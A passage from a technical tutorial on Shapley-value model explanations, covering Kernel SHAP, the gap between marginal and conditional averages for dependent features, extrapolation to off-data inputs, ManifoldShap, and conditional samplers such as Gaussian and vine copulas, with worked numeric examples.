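In 2017, Lundberg and Lee also replaced the conditional average with the marginal average by assuming independence. They called independence an optional assumption that simplifies the computation, and cited four earlier methods that made it. These included the sampling algorithm above and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the input.

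These papers assumed independence to make a conditional calculation feasible. The 2010 paper instead chose its distribution deliberately and did not present it as an approximation to the data.

### How Kernel SHAP works

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's best-known algorithm, takes its form from LIME. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already pointed out that Shapley values fit into LIME's framework if the regression uses a particular set of weights. Kernel SHAP uses such weights to obtain all M scores from one regression.

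Each observation in this regression is a subset S. The explanatory variables are M columns of zeros and ones that record which features are known, and the outcome is v(S). The regression approximates v(S) by a constant φ_0 plus the scores of the known features, and chooses the scores that minimise

Σ_S k(S) ( v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{j in S} φ_j )²

with weights

k(S) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) )

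Here C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets with |S| features. For the empty and full sets, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces an exact fit. As a result, φ_0 equals v(∅) and the scores sum to f(x) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the solution is the set of Shapley values. LIME's usual weights are heuristic and do not give this result.

The two-feature example from the start can serve as a check. The marginal average gave v(∅) = 0.4, v({1}) = 0.5, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 0. The exact fits require φ_0 = 0.4 and φ_1 + φ_2 = −0.4. The subsets {1} and {2} have equal weights, so the regression minimises

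(0.5 − 0.4 − φ_1)² + (0 − 0.4 − φ_2)²

Substituting φ_2 = −0.4 − φ_1 turns this into (0.1 − φ_1)² + φ_1², which is smallest at φ_1 = 0.05. Then φ_2 = −0.45. These are the marginal Shapley values found earlier.

With many features, Kernel SHAP does not use every subset. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Draw a subset size s with probability proportional to 1 / (s(M − s)), then choose s features at random. Repeat until there are enough different subsets, and add the empty and full sets.
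2. For each subset, estimate v(S) with the marginal average over K background rows.
3. Solve the regression, weighting each sampled subset by the number of times it came up.

In this procedure, sampling subsets shortens the regression, and the independence assumption makes each v(S) easy to estimate. Aas and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses the independence assumption only in step 2, where it estimates v(S). An analyst can therefore replace that step with a conditional estimate and leave the rest unchanged.

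Sampling works well because the weights are very uneven. Ten features have 1,022 subsets besides the empty and full sets. The 20 subsets with one or nine known features have 39% of the total weight, and a subset with one known feature has 70 times the weight of a subset with five. Each v(S) also helps determine all M scores. Olsen and Jullum contrast this with methods that sample feature orders, which use only some of the computed values for any one feature.

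Olsen and Jullum also found a more efficient way to sample subsets. Weighting each subset by the number of times it is sampled adds noise, so they calculated the weights from the sampling probabilities instead. Their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer subsets than the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP for the same accuracy. The gain applies to both marginal and conditional Shapley values, because they differ only in how they define v(S).

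For the same reason, sampling more subsets cannot correct for dependence between features. As the sample grows, the scores converge to the Shapley values of whatever v(S) is used in the regression. The two-feature calculation above used all four subsets and exact probabilities, so it had no sampling error, but it still gave feature 1 a score of 0.05 instead of the conditional 0.20. Changing v({1}) from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same regression gives 0.20. Adding background rows doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of the marginal average more precise.

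If two runs of Kernel SHAP with different random subsets give nearly the same scores, the sampling error is probably small. The agreement doesn't measure the effect of dependence between features, so an analyst could easily mistake precision for accuracy. Theoretical guarantees can also leave out this effect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated in 2010 that about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of scores within 0.01 of their actual values, even in the worst case, but those values were for independent, uniformly distributed features. Aas and colleagues ran simulations that used every subset, so sampling subsets added no error, and the marginal average still gave inaccurate conditional Shapley values for dependent features.

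### The error in a linear model

Linear models make it possible to calculate the error exactly. Let f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_Mx_M. Under the marginal average, adding feature j to a subset replaces b_jE[X_j] with b_jx_j, so v(S) changes by the same amount for every S. The weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1, which gives

φ_j = b_j(x_j − E[X_j])

In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the model is 2x_1 − 3x_2 + 4, both features have a mean of zero, and the input is (1/2, 1/3). Each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, so the scores are 1 and −1. This formula needs no sampling, and for a linear model it gives the exact marginal Shapley values even when the features are strongly dependent.

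The conditional values differ because knowing a feature also changes the expected values of the removed ones. Aas and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the conditional average is the model's output with each removed feature set to its conditional mean.

Now let f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2, where both features are standard normal with correlation r. The mean of x_2 given x_1 is then rx_1, and the mean of x_1 given x_2 is rx_2. This gives the following values of v(S):

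| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | b_1x_1 | b_1x_1 + r b_2x_1 |
| 2 | b_2x_2 | b_2x_2 + r b_1x_2 |
| Both | b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 | b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 |

The marginal Shapley value of feature 1 is b_1x_1. Its conditional value averages the change when feature 1 comes first and the change when it comes second:

φ_1 = ½(b_1x_1 + r b_2x_1) + ½(b_1x_1 − r b_1x_2)
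= b_1x_1 + (r/2)(b_2x_1 − b_1x_2)

For feature 2, the same steps give b_2x_2 − (r/2)(b_2x_1 − b_1x_2). The two corrections cancel, so both versions sum to f(x). Rozenfeld gives the same formulas for features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The formulas also require each feature's conditional mean to be a linear function of the other feature, which is true for normal features but doesn't follow from the mean, variance and correlation alone.

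Suppose the model uses only feature 1, so that b_1 = 1 and b_2 = 0. With r = 0.9 and x = (1, 1), the marginal scores are 1 and 0, and the conditional scores are 0.55 and 0.45, which are averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If feature 1 comes first, it takes v from 0 to 1 and feature 2 adds nothing. If feature 2 comes first, it raises the expected value of x_1 to 0.9, and feature 1 adds only 0.1.

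The gap of 0.45 is an error only if the analyst wants the conditional Shapley values. The marginal values are exactly 1 and 0, and Rozenfeld argues that these are the ones to compute.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts death within five years, trained on health survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal average gave body mass index a score of zero. The conditional average, which the paper calculated by assuming the features were normally distributed, gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features in the model.

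Correlation also makes the conditional scores harder to estimate by sampling. Under the marginal average, a feature in a linear model causes the same change in every order, so a single order is enough. Under the conditional average, feature 1 in the example above contributes either 1 or 0.1 depending on the order, so a small sample of orders could give a score far from 0.55. In the same paper's simulation with three features, estimates of the conditional scores converged more slowly at higher correlations.

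A high correlation can still come with a small gap, because the gap, (r/2)(b_2x_1 − b_1x_2), also depends on the coefficients and the input. If both coefficients are 1 and x = (1, 1), the gap is zero at any correlation. If the coefficients are 1 and −1, the same input has marginal scores of 1 and −1, but at r = 0.9 the conditional scores are 0.1 and −0.1.

Averaging the absolute gap over all inputs gives the MAE of the marginal average as an estimate of the conditional Shapley values:

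| Correlation r | b = (1, 1) | b = (1, 0) | b = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

For comparison, the marginal score of a feature with a coefficient of 1 or −1 averages 0.80 in absolute value. When the coefficients are equal, the MAE peaks at a correlation of 2/3 and then falls, because the two features take increasingly similar values and already receive similar scores. When the coefficients have opposite signs, the MAE keeps rising. An analyst therefore can't determine from a table of correlations alone how far the two kinds of score will differ.

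### Grouping dependent features

In these two-feature examples, the marginal and conditional averages differ only in how they divide the total between the features. If the analyst treats both features as a single group, both methods give the group a score of f(x) minus the average output.

Jullum and colleagues proposed group scores, which extend this idea to any number of groups. The features in a group are always known together or removed together. In a car insurance example, they divided 23 features into three groups: personal information, track record and car information. This reduced the number of subsets from 8,388,608 to eight.

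Grouping also weakens the independence assumption, because the marginal average then requires only that the groups are independent of each other. Features within a group can depend on each other in any way, since their values always come from the same row, either x or a background row. This would no longer hold if each feature were drawn separately.

Whether the groups are independent depends on how the analyst forms them. Grouping by subject makes the scores easy to read, but the groups may still be related. In the insurance data, income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in the car information group, but people with higher incomes probably tend to own more expensive cars. Jullum and colleagues estimated conditional distributions for the groups in this example rather than assuming independence.

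Grouping features by dependence makes the assumption more plausible. Aas and colleagues measured the dependence between each pair of features with Kendall's τ, a correlation based on ranks, and used 1 − |τ| as the distance between them. They then repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their least dependent members. This turned the 28 features in the mortgage data into 12 groups. The method can miss dependence that doesn't appear between pairs of features, as with the three coin flips above.

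Aas and colleagues used the groups only to present their results. They calculated a score for each feature, then added up the scores in each group. Grouping at this stage saves no computation and does not remove the effect that dependence between features has on the scores. For one customer, the same group raised the risk of default the most according to the conditional method but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

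Adding up feature scores can also give a different answer from scoring the groups directly. Suppose a model returns 1 only when three features all equal 1, the input is (1, 1, 1), and the baseline is all zeros. Each feature gets a score of 1/3, so features 1 and 2 together get 2/3. But if features 1 and 2 are scored as one group and feature 3 as another, each group gets 1/2, because both groups are equally necessary for an output of 1.

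Jullum and colleagues proved that the two calculations agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Under these conditions, the analyst can also calculate each feature's score using only the features in its group. Two groups of ten features would need 1,024 subsets each, instead of 1,048,576 for all 20 features together, and no conditional distribution would involve more than ten features. They note that real applications rarely meet both conditions. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.87 within groups, the two calculations differed little as long as the correlation between groups was small.

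Larger groups of features make independence more plausible but give less detailed explanations. If a bank combines income and debts into one group called finances, an applicant could learn that their finances raised the estimated risk by five percentage points, but not whether their income or their debts did so.

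## Evaluating a model on inputs that do not occur

Assuming that features are independent gives the wrong weights to the model's outputs, and it can also require evaluating the model on inputs that do not occur. To compute the marginal average, software combines one person's values for the known features with another person's values for the removed features, and the completed row may describe someone who could not exist. The model's output for that row still goes into the average.

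Suppose the credit model uses age and years in work, and the applicant is 22. When age is known and years in work is removed, a background row from a 55-year-old might supply a value of 33. The model then scores a 22-year-old who started work 11 years before birth. This is an off-data input, a combination of feature values with little or no probability in the real data. Many papers call such inputs "off-manifold".

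When features depend more strongly on each other, mixing values from different rows produces more inputs that do not occur in real data. Suppose two features are normally distributed, and an ellipse contains the most typical 99% of real rows. If the two values come from different rows, 4% of the mixed inputs fall outside the ellipse at a correlation of 0.5, 35% at 0.9, and 77% at 0.99.

### Outputs that training does not determine

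Training fits a model to real rows, and analysts check its accuracy on other real rows. Neither step restricts what the model returns for a 22-year-old with 33 years of work experience.

For example, let x_1 = 1 for applicants over 40 and x_2 = 1 for applicants with more than 20 years in work. Suppose the two always match in the data, with half the applicants at (1, 1) and half at (0, 0). The four models below all return 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so their outputs are identical on every real row. The last two columns give the marginal Shapley values for an applicant at (1, 1).

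| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x_1 × x_2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x_1 + 4x_1(1 − x_2) | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | −1.00 |

If the outputs at the two off-data inputs are a and b, then v({1}) = (1 + a)/2 and v({2}) = (1 + b)/2. The Shapley formula gives

φ_1 = (1 + a − b)/4 and φ_2 = (1 + b − a)/4

The real data fix only the sum of the scores, 0.5. A model's outputs on inputs that do not occur determine how that sum is split between the two features, and any split is possible. The conditional average gives 0.25 to each feature for all four models, because each feature determines the other.

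### Extrapolation in permutation importance

In practice, the learning algorithm determines what a model returns on inputs unlike its training data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied the consequences for permutation importance, which scores a feature by shuffling its column and recording how much the model's error rises. Shuffling creates mixed inputs, just as the marginal average does when it removes a single feature.

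They simulated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the outcome

y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_10 + noise

Only x_1 and x_2 could depend on each other. Each of 50 simulations fitted a linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to 2,000 rows. When all the features were independent, the three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked both above x_3, x_4 and x_5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x_9 too. The linear regression kept the correct order because a straight line fitted to the data stays accurate beyond the data if the true relationship is linear.

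A smaller simulation shows why the forest's predictions are wrong. The outcome was x_1 plus a little noise, so x_2 had no effect, but the two features were correlated at 0.9. Hardly any data lie in the corner where x_1 is high and x_2 is low. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, and in this corner those rows can come from either the high or the low end of the data. The forest averages many trees, so its prediction there falls between the high and low outcomes and is too low. Reducing x_2 alone therefore reduces the forest's output, which makes x_2 look important. The problem with the neural networks was that their outputs away from the data varied widely from one trained network to the next.

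Whether the forest's ranking is an error depends on the question being asked. Hooker and colleagues wanted to learn about the process that generated the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given. An auditor could reply that the forest's output does change with x_2 in that corner.

They recommend drawing the shuffled feature's values from their distribution given the other features, retraining the model without the feature's information, or, ideally, both. The choice can matter on real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high when they only shuffled it, but quite low when they also retrained the forest.

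These remedies also change what the score means. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated the true conditional importances for the ten-feature simulation. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduced the importance of x_1 and x_2 from 0.167 to 0.033, because each adds little once the other is known. That is less than the 0.044 for x_7, whose coefficient is half as large.

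### How much it matters for Shapley values

Off-data evaluation is routine for Shapley values, since most software computes the marginal average. How much harm it does depends on the model.

Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features. They used SHAP to explain a linear regression that also included products of pairs of features. For a house with a market value of $8,800 and a predicted value of about $6,000, SHAP gave the property-tax rate a score of $448,000. The scores have to sum to the prediction minus the average output, so the other 12 features must have had a combined score of about −$465,000. The model predicted a value of −$1 million for one of the mixed inputs used to compute these scores.

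The regression had the best test accuracy of the three models they examined, with an R² of 0.92, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. The likely cause is that large coefficients on the products cancel out for real houses but not for unusual combinations. They report that extrapolation had little effect overall for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. A standard random forest averages training outcomes, so it cannot predict a value outside their range.

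They also plotted the outputs for the mixed inputs, which is easy to do for any model. If many of these outputs lie far outside the range of predictions for real data, the scores are suspect. But such a plot would not reveal the problem in the simulated forest, where the off-data outputs were wrong but plausible.

An analyst also cannot rely on readers to notice when off-data inputs have distorted an explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley methods for high-stakes decisions, analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to the version that draws each removed feature separately, although it produces more off-data inputs. Slack and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also deliberately make a model's explanation misleading by altering the model's behaviour on off-data inputs.

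Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls extrapolation a "genuine cost" when the analyst wants to know which features carry information about the prediction. But the strong correlations that cause extrapolation also make the conditional alternative unreliable. In his simulations with 500 rows, the 95% confidence intervals for the conditional importance of two features with a correlation of 0.9 contained the true value in only 73% and 68% of runs.

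### Are conditional averages immune?

An exact conditional average gives no weight to impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues presented it as robust to changes in the model's behavior away from the data, but many inputs there are rare rather than impossible. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues examined whether changing a model at rare inputs can alter its conditional explanations.

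They call a value function strongly T-robust if, for any two models f_1 and f_2 and any density p,

max over x of |f_1(x) − f_2(x)| p(x) ≤ ε

guarantees that v(S) differs by at most Tε between the models, for every S. The condition lets the models differ more where data are rarer. With ε = 0.01, they can differ by 1 where the density is 0.01 and by 100 where it is 0.0001. Yeh and colleagues proved that neither the baseline version nor the conditional average is strongly T-robust for any finite T.

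The conditional average gives a completed input x the weight p(x)/p(x_S). If the models differ at x by the maximum, ε/p(x), then x contributes ε/p(x_S) to the difference in v(S), however rare x is. These contributions can add up over all combinations of values of the removed features. Suppose ten binary features are removed, 5% of rows share the known values, and ε = 0.0001. The 1,024 possible completions can together change v(S) by 1,024 × 0.0001 / 0.05, or about 2.

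However, the definition is very demanding. It allows f(x) itself to change by ε/p(x), so any value function that equals f(x) when all features are known fails it at rare inputs. It also allows unlimited changes, whereas a credit model returns a probability, which cannot change by more than 1. If such a model's outputs change on some set of inputs, the conditional v(S) changes by at most the probability of that set given the known values.

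For the two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, someone who changed the model only outside the 99% ellipse would move the conditional average with one feature known by at most 0.01, averaged over real inputs, but could move the marginal average by 0.35. Conditional explanations are therefore much harder to change this way in typical cases, though they are easier to change for an applicant whose known values are rare.

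Yeh and colleagues also trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and built in a dependence on sex. A second version of the network made the same prediction for over 99% of test rows but behaved differently on inputs outside the data distribution. For this version, the baseline and marginal scores for sex fell sharply and became negative. The conditional scores fell by more than half.

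The conditional scores were estimates, so that drop does not measure the weakness of an exact conditional average. One set came from sampling with an approximate density, and the other from a separate network trained to predict v(S). For the second set, the researchers altered this network instead of the model being explained. The result still matters to users, because they almost never have exact conditional averages.

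### Weighting by the density

As a remedy, Yeh and colleagues proposed multiplying the baseline version by the density of the completed input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) p(x_S, b_R)

The function v(S) is the model's output multiplied by the data density p at one input, so off-data inputs contribute almost nothing. For two models f_1 and f_2, the values of v(S) differ by exactly |f_1 − f_2| p at that input, which makes the function strongly T-robust with T = 1. It is also the only function that satisfies the full list of requirements, which includes this kind of robustness.

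The calculation needs a density but no conditional distributions. A classifier trained to tell real inputs from mixed ones provides an estimate of this density. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being real, the input's estimated density is proportional to c/(1 − c). For images from 50 classes, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a network that predicts the conditional average. Calculating the Shapley values then took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method.

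The drawback is that the scores explain f(x)p(x) instead of f(x). *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent standard normal features and the model f(x) = exp(x_1²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x_1²/2 − x_2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x_1 and leaves exp(−x_2²/2). When the baselines are drawn from the data, feature 1 gets a score of zero for every input, although it is the only feature the model uses.

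### Restricting the average to the data

Taufiq and colleagues proposed ManifoldShap, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged but discards off-data inputs. The analyst first chooses a region Z where the data lie, which must contain the input x. For each subset, the method fills in the removed features from background rows, discards the completed rows that fall outside Z, and averages the model's outputs over the rest:

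v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | (x_S, X_R) is in Z ]

Their general definition allows fixing one feature to cause changes in others. The formula above applies when it does not.

The region Z can be all inputs with a density above some threshold ε, or the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99%. With a density threshold, ManifoldShap is strongly T-robust with T = 1/ε, because the models can differ by at most 1/ε times the permitted amount anywhere in Z. Taufiq and colleagues also propose a definition of robustness that allows the models to differ by any amount outside Z. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their ManifoldShap values of v(S) differ by at most δ. They proved that the marginal, conditional and density-weighted versions lack this guarantee.

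The size of the region affects the answer. For example, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the model is f(x) = x_2, and x_1 is known to be 2, then the conditional average of the model's output is 1.80 and the marginal average is 0.

| Share of real data in Z | Background rows kept | v({1}) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 1.73 |
| 99% | 21% | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 33% | 1.09 |
| 100% (no restriction) | 100% | 0 |

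A small region protects more against extrapolation but brings the result close to the conditional average here. Like the conditional average, ManifoldShap then gives credit to features the model does not use. In the earlier example where x_1 and x_2 always match, it gives each feature 0.25, even for the model that uses only x_1. Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy about what causes the model's output.

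They measured both sides of the trade-off in a simulation where x_1 and x_2 had a correlation of 0.85 and the outcome equalled x_1. One model returned x_1 everywhere. The other returned x_1 inside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data and x_1 + 5x_2 outside it. Both had a test error of zero. Across 500 explained predictions of the first model, x_2 received a larger score than x_1 in 4% of cases with ManifoldShap, over 30% with the exact conditional average, and none with an interventional average that allowed for the effect of x_1 on x_2. Across 500 predictions of the second model, x_2 received the larger score in about 10% of cases with ManifoldShap and over 50% with the interventional average.

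The next test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a data set on crime in US communities. The models relied only on a race variable for real inputs but behaved differently on inputs unlike the data. With ManifoldShap, race had the largest score in most of the 500 explained cases, and neither of the two irrelevant features added by the researchers ever did. With the marginal, conditional and density-weighted versions, an irrelevant feature had the largest score more often than race.

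The design favoured ManifoldShap in two ways. The researchers used the same estimated region to define where the models behaved differently and where ManifoldShap evaluated them, but a real analyst would not know that boundary. They also made the irrelevant features correlate with race, which by design gives those features credit under the conditional average.

Most of the work in this method is estimating the region. An analyst can train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from mixed ones, as in this test, or estimate the density and apply a threshold. Either is easier than estimating a conditional distribution for every subset, because the same region is used for all subsets and inputs. The method also needs no more runs of f than the marginal average. However, the estimate will be least certain at the edge of the data, where there are few rows to help determine which inputs belong,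 and there is no standard rule for choosing the threshold.

Discarding rows also makes the average noisier. By the table's figures, an analyst with 100 background rows and a 99% region would have about 21 rows left. With many dependent features, some subsets may have no rows left, and the analyst would need a larger background sample or a different way to estimate v(S).

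## Sampling from an estimated conditional distribution

ManifoldShap and the density-weighted version change the value function so that nobody has to estimate conditional distributions. Other methods keep the conditional average and estimate the distributions it needs. For each subset S, the software draws K sets of values for the removed features from an estimate of p(x_R | x_S), combines each set with the known values, and averages the model's outputs:

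v̂(S) = (1/K) Σ_k f(x_S, x_R^(k))

Only the source of the draws differs from Kernel SHAP with the marginal average.

*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) is an R package, with a Python wrapper, that offers most of these samplers through a single function. The user picks a sampler by name, and the package takes 1,000 draws per subset by default. Each sampler makes different assumptions about the features and works badly on data that violate them.

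### Weighting similar rows

The simplest sampler reuses training rows that resemble the input x on the known features. It assumes that the removed features have nearly the same distribution in those rows as they do given x_S. Aas and colleagues measure the resemblance between x and a training row x^i by

D = √( (x_S − x_S^i)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − x_S^i) / |S| )

where Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the known features. This is the Mahalanobis distance, scaled by the number of known features. It counts differences in standard deviations, so units don't matter, and it adjusts for correlation. Suppose two known features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and x_S = (1, 1). The rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) are equally far from x_S on a plain scatter plot. Their scaled distances are 0.73 and 3.16, because a high value of one feature rarely comes with a low value of the other.

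Each row then gets the weight

w = exp( −D² / (2σ²) )

where σ is the bandwidth. The method keeps the rows with the largest weights until they account for, say, 90% of the total. It overwrites their known features with the values from x, runs the model, and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

Choosing σ takes the most computation. Aas and colleagues used a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion, a formula that balances closeness of fit against flexibility. Ideally, the software would apply it to every subset and every input. They also tried a faster version with one σ for all subsets of the same size, and a fixed σ of 0.1.

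With σ = 0.1, a row at a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.61, and a row at 0.3 gets only 0.01. The number of rows within 0.3 therefore gives a rough idea of how much data the estimate uses. For 2,000 rows of normal features and an input at the exact centre of the data, where rows are densest, the expected numbers are:

| Known features | Rows within a distance of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 472 |
| 3 | 69 |
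| 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.5 |

Correlation between the features does not change these counts, since the distance adjusts for it. When no row is close to x, the method still returns an estimate, because only the relative weights matter. The nearest one or two rows then determine the whole estimate, no matter how different they are from x.

### Fitting a normal distribution

A second sampler assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The software estimates the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ once from the training data, and splits them into blocks for the known and removed features. Given x_S, the removed features are again normal, with

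mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The first formula is a linear regression of the removed features on the known ones, and the second is the covariance of its residuals. For example, if three standard normal features have pairwise correlations of 0.8 and only x_1 = 2 is known, x_3 has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Also knowing that x_2 = 0 lowers the mean to 0.89 and the standard deviation to 0.54.

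The formulas allow only straight-line relationships. The covariance also doesn't depend on the known values, so incomes would have to vary as much among 22-year-olds as among 50-year-olds.

Skewed features cause another problem. In the earlier example, a fitted normal distribution made about 9% of incomes negative, and conditioning can raise that share. If the applicants' ages have a mean of 45, a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.4 with income, 20% of the incomes drawn for a 24-year-old are negative. A conditional sampler that assumes the wrong distribution can therefore also produce off-data inputs for the model.

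### Rows for small subsets, a normal distribution for large ones

Row weighting works better when few features are known, and the normal distribution works better when more are known. Aas and colleagues therefore used row weighting for subsets of up to three known features and the normal distribution for the rest.

When many features are known, row weighting has few nearby rows to use, while the normal distribution can still be fitted to the whole training set. Assuming the wrong distribution shape probably causes the most error when few features are known. If only one feature out of ten is known, the sampler has to fill in the other nine, and their conditional distribution may be wide, skewed or have several peaks. Nine known features often confine the remaining one to a narrow range.

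With ten features, row weighting handles only 175 of the 1,022 subsets between the empty and full sets, but these receive 39% of the weight in Kernel SHAP's regression, so accurate estimates for them matter disproportionately. Aas and colleagues chose the three-feature limit informally and suggest cross-validation as a more systematic way to set it.

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula keeps the convenient formulas but drops the assumption that each feature is normal. A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed on its own. By a theorem of Abe Sklar's, any joint distribution splits into these two parts. The sampler takes the individual distributions from the data and assumes a normal form only for the dependence:

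1. Convert each value to a normal score, v_j = Φ⁻¹(F̂_j(x_j)). Here F̂_j(x_j) is the share of training rows with a value no higher than x_j, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.
2. Treat the scores as multivariate normal, and draw scores for the removed features given the known ones.
3. Convert each drawn score back to the feature's own scale, x_j = F̂_j⁻¹(Φ(v_j)).

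If the 24-year-old is among the youngest 8% of applicants, the age score is −1.4. With a correlation of 0.4 between the scores, the income score has a mean of −0.56, which corresponds to the 29th percentile of incomes in the training data. The sampler can no longer produce a negative income unless one occurs in the data.

### The experiments of 2019

Aas and colleagues tested these samplers on simulated data with known distributions. They drew 2,000 training rows, trained a model, explained 100 predictions, and repeated this ten times.

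The experiments with three features used normal distributions, skewed and heavy-tailed ones, and mixtures of two clusters. The models were linear regressions and ensembles of decision trees. For the linear model with normal features, every conditional sampler did better than the marginal average once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The normal sampler did best on normal data, and row weighting did best on the two clusters. No method of choosing the bandwidth was consistently best. For the linear model, the information criterion did better than a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 on normal features and worse on skewed ones.

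They then moved to ten features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. The skewed, heavy-tailed case gave these errors for the tree ensemble:

| Source of the draws | MAE |
|---|---|
| Marginal average | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Row weighting | 0.307 |
| Row weighting up to three known features, copula for more | 0.236 |
| Row weighting up to three known features, normal for more | 0.199 |

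The best combination removed 83% of the marginal average's error. The copula did worse than the normal distribution, even though the features were far from normal. Matching each feature's own distribution evidently doesn't help much if the assumed dependence is wrong.

They had set the parameters of this simulation to resemble a real data set on mortgage defaults, and they applied the combination that had performed best to that data set. Its 28 features summarised a year of daily account balances and transactions. An ensemble of 50 trees, trained on 12,696 customers, predicted the probability of default. The comparison mentioned earlier comes from this data set. The feature group that reduced one customer's predicted risk the most under the marginal average increased it the most under the conditional estimate.

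Aas and colleagues trust the combined sampler more because of the simulations. However, nobody knows the true conditional values for this customer, and the two averages measure different things when features depend on each other. The reversal is good evidence that the choice matters in practice, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

### Vine copulas

A Gaussian copula makes the link between two features equally strong at both ends of their ranges, and it makes joint extremes rare. Real features may behave differently. The Clayton copula, for example, is a standard family that links low values closely. With a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 2/3, the probability that one feature is in its lowest 1% when the other is in its lowest 1% is 84%, compared with only 5% for the highest 1%. A Gaussian copula with the same rank correlation gives 48% at both ends.

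Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, found this kind of failure in the abalone data, where small snails are small in every respect. When they fixed shell weight at a low value and sampled length and viscera weight, the Gaussian copula produced combinations far outside the range of the training data.

Vine copulas avoid the problem by building the joint distribution from two-feature copulas, each of which can have a different shape. For three features,

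p(x_1, x_2, x_3) = p_1 p_2 p_3 × c_12 × c_23 × c_13|2

where p_1, p_2 and p_3 are the features' own densities. The factor c_12 describes the dependence between features 1 and 2, and c_23 that between features 2 and 3. The last factor, c_13|2, describes whatever dependence remains between features 1 and 3 once feature 2 is known. Ten features need 45 such factors. Because each involves only two features at a time, a few thousand rows can be enough to estimate its shape without choosing a formula in advance.

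To keep this manageable, the method usually assumes that c_13|2 is the same for every value of x_2. If feature 2 is income, the link between age and debts that remains after accounting for income must be the same for poor and rich applicants. Categorical features also complicate many vine methods, and Aas, Nagler and colleagues left the snails' sex out of their analysis.

The sampler converts the features one at a time into independent, uniformly distributed numbers, starting with the percentile of x_1, then the percentile of x_2 among cases with that x_1, and so on. It keeps the numbers for the known features, draws new ones for the removed features, and reverses the conversion. This is fast only if the known features come first or last in the vine's order. With the order 1-2-3-4, the sampler can easily draw features 3 and 4 given 1 and 2, but drawing 2 and 3 given 1 and 4 requires slow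 numerical integration. The software therefore fits many vines with different orders, about 256 for ten features.

A faster alternative draws nothing and instead reweights the training rows. If u denotes the features' percentiles, row k gets the weight

w_k = c(u_R^k, u_S) / c(u_R^k)

which is high when the row's values for the removed features go well with the known values of x. The row's own values for the known features play no part. A 55-year-old's income and debts can help explain a 22-year-old's prediction if they would be plausible for a 22-year-old, whereas distance-based weighting would discard that row because of its age.

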